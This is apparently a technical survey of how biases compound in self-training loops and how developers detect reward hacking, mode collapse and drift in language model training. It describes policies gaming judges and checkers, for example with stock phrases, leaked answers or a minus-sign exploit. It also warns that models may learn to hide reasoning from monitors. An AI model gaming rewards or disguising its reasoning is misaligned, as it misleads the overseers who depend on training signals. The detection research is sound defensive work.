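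Selection can also backfire through side effects. Suppose people choose warmer replies from a writing model, and each round of selection adds one point of warmth but removes one point of detail. A second model trains on these replies, and the first then trains on the second's output. Half of the loss of detail carries over to the next round, and each lost point of detail also makes the replies 0.75 points colder. Detail eventually settles two points below where it started. Warmth gains one point from selection but loses 1.5 from the reduced detail, so it ends half a point lower.

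Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind of reversal. But repeated training would not reach the steady state they calculate, because part of any deviation from that state grows by a factor of 1.64 on each pass through the two models.

They also tested two language models, one for summaries and one for paraphrases, each trained only on data from the other. Each model's scores on its own task barely changed. Human selection has backfired in image models and simplified mathematical models, but this experiment gives no evidence that it does in language models.

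### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

The most formal case for optimism is in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which argues that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model and protect it from amplifying its own biases. For its log-probability reward, the main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model can represent the best policy for the training objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its most likely response a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
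- The most likely response always leads the runner-up by at least γ in log probability.
- The KL coefficient β is no larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs per round.

After T rounds, consider the prompts on which the policy gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

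Here κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. The second term in the square brackets shrinks with every round, which is the basis for the claim that the effect of a poor start fades exponentially.

That claim is weaker than it looks. The minimum probability c covers every round, including the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. So the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round, and adding more rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with low confidence still weakens the guarantee, because it lowers c.

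The theorem is more relevant to short answers than to long texts, because long texts make c very small. If the model gives each word of a 200-word reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The term 1/√c is then about 38,000, so n would have to exceed a billion before the bound ruled anything out.

A model with a systematic bias can satisfy all four assumptions, because none of them is about quality. Suppose the model is 1.2 times as likely to flatter a user as to correct them. With 10,000 training pairs, β can be at most about 0.01. One ideal round with β at 0.01 raises the odds to the power of 101, so flattery becomes about 100 million times as likely as correction. This meets the theorem's definition of success, and so would writing the same story almost every time.

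The theorem doesn't apply to a loop in which a judge writes grades, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because the reward isn't the log probability.

### When bias has grown, levelled off or shrunk

The experiments give better reasons for optimism than the theorem does, because they identify changes to a loop that limited growth:

| Outcome | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over several rounds | Training continued from the latest model, with a constant preference for its text | Planted traits in DPO (Roe and colleagues) |
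| A first increase, then no clear trend | Each round restarted from the same model but used synthetic text | The gender gap with continued openings (Proskurina and colleagues) |
| Saturation | The trait became extreme, or restarts limited how far each round could go | Planted traits in DPO (Roe and colleagues) |
| Decay | Each round restarted, with no reward and little data | Planted traits in chat replies (Roe and colleagues) |
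| Correction | The preference model learned from new rankings and the policy restarted | The irrelevant trait by the fifth round (Hahm and colleagues) |
| Correction | A separate, larger model kept the best 70% of passages | Compositionality no longer collapsed, though it did with random filtering (Guo and colleagues) |

Restarting is the simplest of these measures, but it discards real improvements along with the bias unless developers can carry the improvements over in the data. For open-ended tasks, the most useful experiment that none of these projects ran would be to train one policy with a biased judge for several rounds and change only the starting point of each round.

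## Detecting hacking, collapse and drift during training

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's reward peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, so a developer waiting for the reward to fall would not have stopped early.

### A held-out evaluator

In the basic test, the developer saves the policy at regular intervals, has each checkpoint answer the same unseen prompts, and scores the answers with a held-out evaluator. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training evaluator. Baldo and colleagues identified reward hacking this way in their story and counselling runs.

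A constant difference between the two scores is weak evidence, because selecting on any noisy score inflates that score. Whether the held-out score rises or falls matters more, but small changes can be noise. Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts, and the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. The standard error of the average change is 0.2/√300, or about 0.012. A fall of 0.01 could easily come from the choice of prompts, but a fall of 0.03 is unlikely to.

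The test fails if both evaluators overrate the same thing. Suppose a habit lowers quality by 0.10 and the held-out judge overrates it by 0.15. The held-out score rises by 0.05, so the developer sees an improvement.

Wang and colleagues may have found a case of this with CHERRL, their environment for planting a known bias in a judge. After training on detailed instructions, the policy that earned a bonus for praising its own answers scored 23.7 on a test of precise instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that some of the habits it learned through reward hacking match what the Arena-Hard judge prefers.

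Using several judges from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but this could mean either that all three were accurate or that they made the same mistakes. Verdicts also depend on the judges' instructions. When the same panel compared the trained medical policy with its base model, its majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on only 28% of prompts, so a developer should run the held-out evaluation both ways.

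Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls an undetected failure structural if no available signal could reveal it, and incidental if a suitable measure exists but nobody has deployed it. A mistake that every available judge shares may be structural until people read the responses. If repeated openings go unnoticed because nobody counts them, the failure is incidental, and a short program can do the counting. Bajaj also describes a bug in a widely used training library that corrupted GRPO's updates while the training loss fell normally. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

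### The self-internalization gap

Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose as a cheaper signal, needs only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy answers with and without seeing the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate each response's average log probability per token with the rubric still in the instructions.
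3. Calculate it again for the same response with only the original prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the responses.

As a formula,

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

where ℓ is a response's average log probability per token. Δ is normally negative because the policy finds these responses more probable when it can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy becomes likely to write such responses without the rubric.

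Suppose a rubric-guided response has three tokens, and the policy assigns them these probabilities:

| Checkpoint | With the rubric | Without the rubric | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 | −0.44 |
| Later | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.85 | −0.14 |

At the early checkpoint, the response's average log probability is −0.34 with the rubric and −0.78 without it. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.44. By the later checkpoint, the policy has become more likely to write this response without the rubric.

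This movement is an improvement only if the rubric-guided responses are good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the runs with the weak judge, where the panel's scores for rubric-guided responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above the scores for the policy's ordinary responses. The check matters because Δ would also approach zero if the policy stopped following the rubric in its instructions. Dierking and colleagues observed a similar failure when one-sided training left models unable to take the other view on request.

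Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise and level off will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's reward. It peaked partway through training with the weak judge, then levelled off or reversed, but kept approaching zero until the final checkpoint with the strong judge.

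The signal also worked for larger policies trained on medical prompts with the weak judge. It peaked at the same step as the panel's reward for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the peak of the training reward. Stopping late therefore did little harm by the panel's measure in these runs, although the policy's HealthBench score fell more noticeably.

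Mahmoud and colleagues also considered whether Δ merely tracks response length. In medicine, responses became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. If length were responsible, Δ should have moved closer to zero under the weak judge, but it stalled. With only one run per configuration, it's unclear how reliable the signal would be.

The gap can't reveal what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap indicated progress until the end of training, yet the panel without a rubric preferred the base model's responses. To measure the gap, a developer also needs access to the policy's token probabilities and enough compute to generate 3,000 responses per checkpoint.

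### An agent that reads the training log

Some habits look suspicious only when a developer compares responses from different stages of training. To make this comparison, Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading saved responses, running Python and keeping track of hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses, step numbers and total training scores, but not to the clean score or the planted bonus.

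The agent compares early responses with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the rising scores, and counts how often it occurs. It then searches the steps in between to find when the habit became common. In one medical run, it noticed that more and more answers ended with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase at different steps and placed the onset at step 91, the same step the researchers had identified using the hidden scores.

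This table compares detectors on the six CHERRL runs that contained hacking. The total error is the sum of the distances between the detector's onset and the researchers':

| Detector | Onsets missed | Total error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 |
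| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 0 | 274 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 |
| Reasoning monitor | 3 | 217 over the other three |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | 3 | 300 over the other three |

Claude Code is a general coding agent without the special procedure. The reasoning monitors read three examples of the policy's written reasoning and final answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately. Both monitors missed all three medical runs.

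The best agent's estimates of onset were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run where the model developed a habit of using a special format. The habit spread so gradually that its onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. The agent chose step 383, which falls within that range.

The monitors also used far fewer tokens, about 0.1 million per run compared with 1.7 million for the best agent, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing steps. Claude Code with the same Qwen model is a fairer comparison. It used more tokens than the agent and had a larger error, which suggests that the agent's procedure helps. The agent cost about five cents per run at the prices the researchers paid.

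The test was easier than real monitoring. Each run had a single planted bias, and the policy had only 4 billion parameters. The agent also worked on completed logs, so it could read late responses in which the habit was obvious. A developer who wants to stop a run early would have to apply the agent repeatedly to an unfinished log. When its tool use was tightly limited, the agent often placed the onset too late, near the end of training.

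All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate. The agent sometimes found the right time but the wrong cause. In the medical run with planted blessings, the Qwen3.5-plus version attributed the hacking to padding with commentary, and in the medical run with self-praise, the Qwen3.5-397B version attributed it to a format template. A developer should therefore confirm the cause before changing the evaluator.

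### Stress-testing the evaluator

An evaluator stress test can help to confirm a suspected cause. The developer takes a response and edits it in two ways, changing the format while keeping the content, and changing the content while keeping the format. A good evaluator should respond strongly to important content and only weakly to format. One summary of the result is

average change in score from format edits / average change in score from content edits

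ignoring the direction of each change. Suppose that early in training, turning a business memo's paragraphs into bullet points changes its score by 0.03, and replacing its rent estimate with an unsupported number changes it by 0.15. The ratio is 0.2. If the same kinds of edits to later memos change the score by 0.12 and 0.04, the ratio is 3. The evaluator may not have changed at all. The policy may have moved towards responses on which the evaluator gives format too much weight.

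The editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was a test of this kind, run before training. Such tests are most useful then, because the developer can still correct the evaluator with little effort.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six automated detectors on games, navigation tasks and simulated robots. Experts had labelled 2,156 episodes. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacking. A revised version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, extends the work to language models. Wang and colleagues point out that it covers DPO but not reinforcement learning with rubrics.

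The figures for games don't apply to open-ended writing. Two of the six detectors track the ratio or correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective, which can be measured in a game, for example by whether the player finished, but not in a counselling reply.

Stress tests avoid that requirement, but they find only the biases that someone thinks to test for. They also assume that the developer can separate content from form. That is reasonable for a memo and its bullet points, but changing a story's rhythm or the order of its scenes can change the story itself. If a language model makes the edits, someone also needs to check that it hasn't altered the meaning.

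### Outliers inside a preference model

The vector that a preference model computes for each response may also reveal hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a method that trains the preference model to keep information that predicts people's choices and discard the rest. To check for hacking, the researchers compare the vectors of new responses with those of responses the policy produced before reinforcement learning.

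They measure how unusual a vector h is by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of the original vectors and Σ describes how they vary. The distance counts a deviation as large if the original responses rarely varied in that direction. Suppose vectors have two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response that is two units from the average on the first component has a D² of 4. One that is a single unit away on the second has a D² of 25.

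If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, the developer can convert D² into the probability of a deviation at least that large. With two components, this probability is e^(−D²/2), or 14% for the first response and about four in a million for the second. Miao and colleagues flag responses whose probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis outlier probability. With a 1% threshold, this share should be about 1% even without hacking, so a rising share is a warning sign of hacking.

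Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues report that hacked responses were outliers while normal responses from the trained policies were not. But GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked, so the test may overlook hacks that GPT-4 failed to recognize. Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training. A developer who does this needs another check, because training then favors exploits that the distance doesn't capture.

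An earlier version of the method, in *InfoRM* (2024), groups the policy's vectors into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original response, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. The paper reports that outliers in ordinary preference models correspond only weakly to overoptimised responses, so developers can't expect this test to work if they add it to an existing preference model.

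Outlier detection can miss a pattern shared by many responses. A counselling reply that opens with "Okay" isn't unusual on its own, even if 60% of replies open that way. If a policy collapses onto one typical response, the share of outliers may even fall. The method can also flag a good response that differs from anything the original policy produced.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect hacking that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention. Their test, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer, and records the average reward. Here are invented results for two models:

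| Share of reasoning kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

TRACE calculates the area under the curve of reward against reasoning, which is similar to the average in the last column. It flags responses that score higher than the policy did on average before reinforcement learning.

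In one experiment, the maths prompts contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. TRACE reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller monitor scored below 0.1. In another maths experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any negative number. The policy kept its ordinary reasoning and added a minus sign at the end, but TRACE detected the hack because the policy's answers were also negative when it was forced to answer early.

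The experiments also show that two simpler signals, reasoning length and KL divergence, are inadequate for detecting hacking, because they changed in similar ways whether or not the policy was hacking.

TRACE needs written reasoning, and one small model that learned a programming loophole stopped writing any. TRACE also assumes that the original policy doesn't hack. A policy that has become much better at a problem might also reach the answer earlier, which could cause a false alarm.

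These experiments used maths and code, where reaching a correct answer normally takes work. A good opening to a story may need little planning, so an early high score wouldn't indicate hacking. TRACE may suit advice better. If a policy recommends whatever the user favours before considering the evidence, its later reasoning may be only a justification. Nobody has shown that TRACE can distinguish this from answering early because the answer is obvious.

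Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACE, also warn that training pressure may teach models to disguise their reasoning to get past a monitor, which is another reason not to rely on reading that reasoning.

### Tracking variety and repeated habits

To detect mode collapse, developers need to compare several responses to each prompt, for example by counting the distinct plots or recommendations. GRPO samples a group of responses for each prompt, so developers can calculate a rough measure without generating more. But training prompts change from step to step, and some allow more variety than others, so checkpoints are easier to compare on a fixed set of test prompts.

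Accuracy can stay nearly constant while output diversity falls. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey of deployed agent systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. According to Bajaj, Pandey also found that no standard metric detected more than two of the seven failures in the study.

Habits that appear across unrelated prompts need a separate check. Baldo and colleagues tracked the spread of "Okay" by testing successive checkpoints on the same held-out conversations. They also checked the final counselling policy for the 20 faults that Dynalize had found in a separate run. More than 90% of replies had at least one of these faults, and the average number of faults per reply had almost tripled during training.

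A developer who doesn't yet know what to look for can compare how often each word, phrase and opening appears in responses from the original policy and the current one. Suppose a phrase rises from 3 of 300 responses to 15 of 300. If the phrase were no more common than before, a change that large would occur about four times in a thousand. But a search over 1,000 phrases would produce about four such changes by chance, so the developer should check the candidates on new prompts.

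Word counts won't show that every story ends in forgiveness if each story phrases the ending differently. A language model can read a batch of stories and suggest plots or arguments they share, and a separate judge can then count how often each one appears. The count may still depend on what the judge classifies as different, as it did in Lee and colleagues' maths experiment.

### Keeping something fixed between rounds

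Over several rounds of training, the evaluator may change along with the policy. A score of 7.6 in round 3 then isn't comparable with a score of 6.0 from the original judge. The developer can keep both old responses and old judges, and score every combination. Here are invented marks out of ten for responses to the same prompts:

| | Responses from the original policy | Responses from round 3 | Difference |
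|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| Round 3 judge | 5.2 | 7.6 | +2.4 |

The score appears to rise by 1.6 points when each round's own judge scores its responses, but by only 0.4 when the frozen original judge scores every round. The new judge also gives the old responses lower scores than the original judge did, so its preference for the newer style is six times as large as the original judge's. This could be a growing bias, or the judge could have become better at recognising quality.

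A frozen judge provides a fixed point of comparison, but it keeps its original mistakes and may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. If it disagrees with another judge, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right.

Blind human comparisons can help settle that. People read unlabeled responses from two rounds in random order and choose the better one. If people truly prefer one round 60% to 40%, about 194 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Readers who see only one response from each model will miss repetition, just as a judge would. Showing them ten from each makes repetition visible but takes longer. People can also like flattery, so the instructions should ask about the quality the trainer intends. Experts may also need to check the facts.

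Developers should compare each round with both the previous round and the original model. A habit that spreads by two percentage points per round may never stand out from the noise between consecutive rounds, but it will have gained 20 points after ten. They should also measure KL divergence from both models.

These checks detect drift, but establishing that the drift has compounded still requires a comparison run from the original model. Roe, Proskurina, Guo and their colleagues all measured traits they had chosen in advance, so their experiments don't show how soon a developer would notice an unexpected trait.

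### Comparing the methods

| Method | Failure it can detect | Access needed | Cost | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluator | Reward gains that don't carry over | Saved responses and a separate evaluator | Moderate to high | Mistakes that both evaluators share |
| Self-internalization gap | Progress on the rubric has stopped | Rubrics and the policy's token probabilities | Moderate | Anything the rubric omits |
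| CHERRL's detection agent | A habit that spreads as scores rise | Training log with prompts, responses and scores | Low | Untested on mixed biases and on runs without hacking |
| Stress test | An evaluator that rewards the wrong feature | Ability to score edited responses | Low to moderate | Biases nobody tests |
| InfoRM's outlier test | Responses unlike those before training | A specially trained preference model | Low once the model exists | Common habits and collapse onto typical text |
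| TRACE | Rewards earned without the expected work | Written reasoning that the developer can cut short | Moderate | Tasks that need little reasoning |
| Variety within prompts | Mode collapse | Several responses per prompt | Low to moderate | One habit shared by otherwise varied responses |
| Habits across prompts | Repeated words, openings and plots | Responses to many unrelated prompts | Low for words, higher for plots | Patterns that the chosen measure doesn't count |
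| Frozen early judge | Changes in the policy or evaluator between rounds | Old judges, old responses and fixed prompts | Low to moderate | The old judge's own biases |
| Blind human comparison | Loss of quality that model judges miss | Readers or experts | High | Preferences that readers share but the trainer doesn't intend |

### Reading a training log

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write business memos, using a judge with a rubric. Every 100 steps, the policy answers the same 300 prompts. On a smaller set, it writes 16 memos per prompt so that a separate judge can count the different recommendations. These are the invented results:

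| Step | Training reward | Held-out score | Self-internalization gap | Different recommendations in 16 memos | Memos with the phrase "three-phase rollout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.44 | 5.1 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.24 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 2.3 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.76 | 0.54 | −0.27 | 1.9 | 81% |

Up to step 100, the policy seems to be improving. The held-out score rises almost as fast as the training reward, and the gap moves towards zero. The small loss of variety could come from removing bad advice.

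By step 200, the held-out score is still rising, but the memos have become noticeably more alike. The developer repeats the count using eight acceptable memos per prompt from each checkpoint. The number of different recommendations falls from 3.4 at step 100 to 2.5 at step 200, so the policy is also losing good alternatives.

After step 200, the training reward rises by another 0.13, a large increase, but the held-out score shows no measurable improvement. Meanwhile, the gap stops closing and one phrase spreads to most memos. Together, these are stronger evidence of hacking than the final drop in the held-out score from 0.55 to 0.54, which could easily be noise.

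The developer samples memos from steps 125, 150 and 175 and finds the phrase in 4%, 5% and 9% of them, so its use rose sharply only after step 150. In a stress test, adding "three-phase rollout" without any detail raises the training score by 0.08, while deleting the analysis of rents lowers it by only 0.02. This suggests that the judge has been accepting the phrase as evidence of a plan for gradual change.

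In 200 blind comparisons of single memos, readers prefer the memo from step 200 to the one from step 400 61% of the time. They prefer step 200 to step 100 only 54% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a clear preference. When they see ten memos from each checkpoint, 65 of 100 readers prefer step 100 because its advice is less repetitive.

Step 100 is the better choice for a tool that many businesses will use. The developer can correct the criterion and resume training from that step, before the phrase became common.
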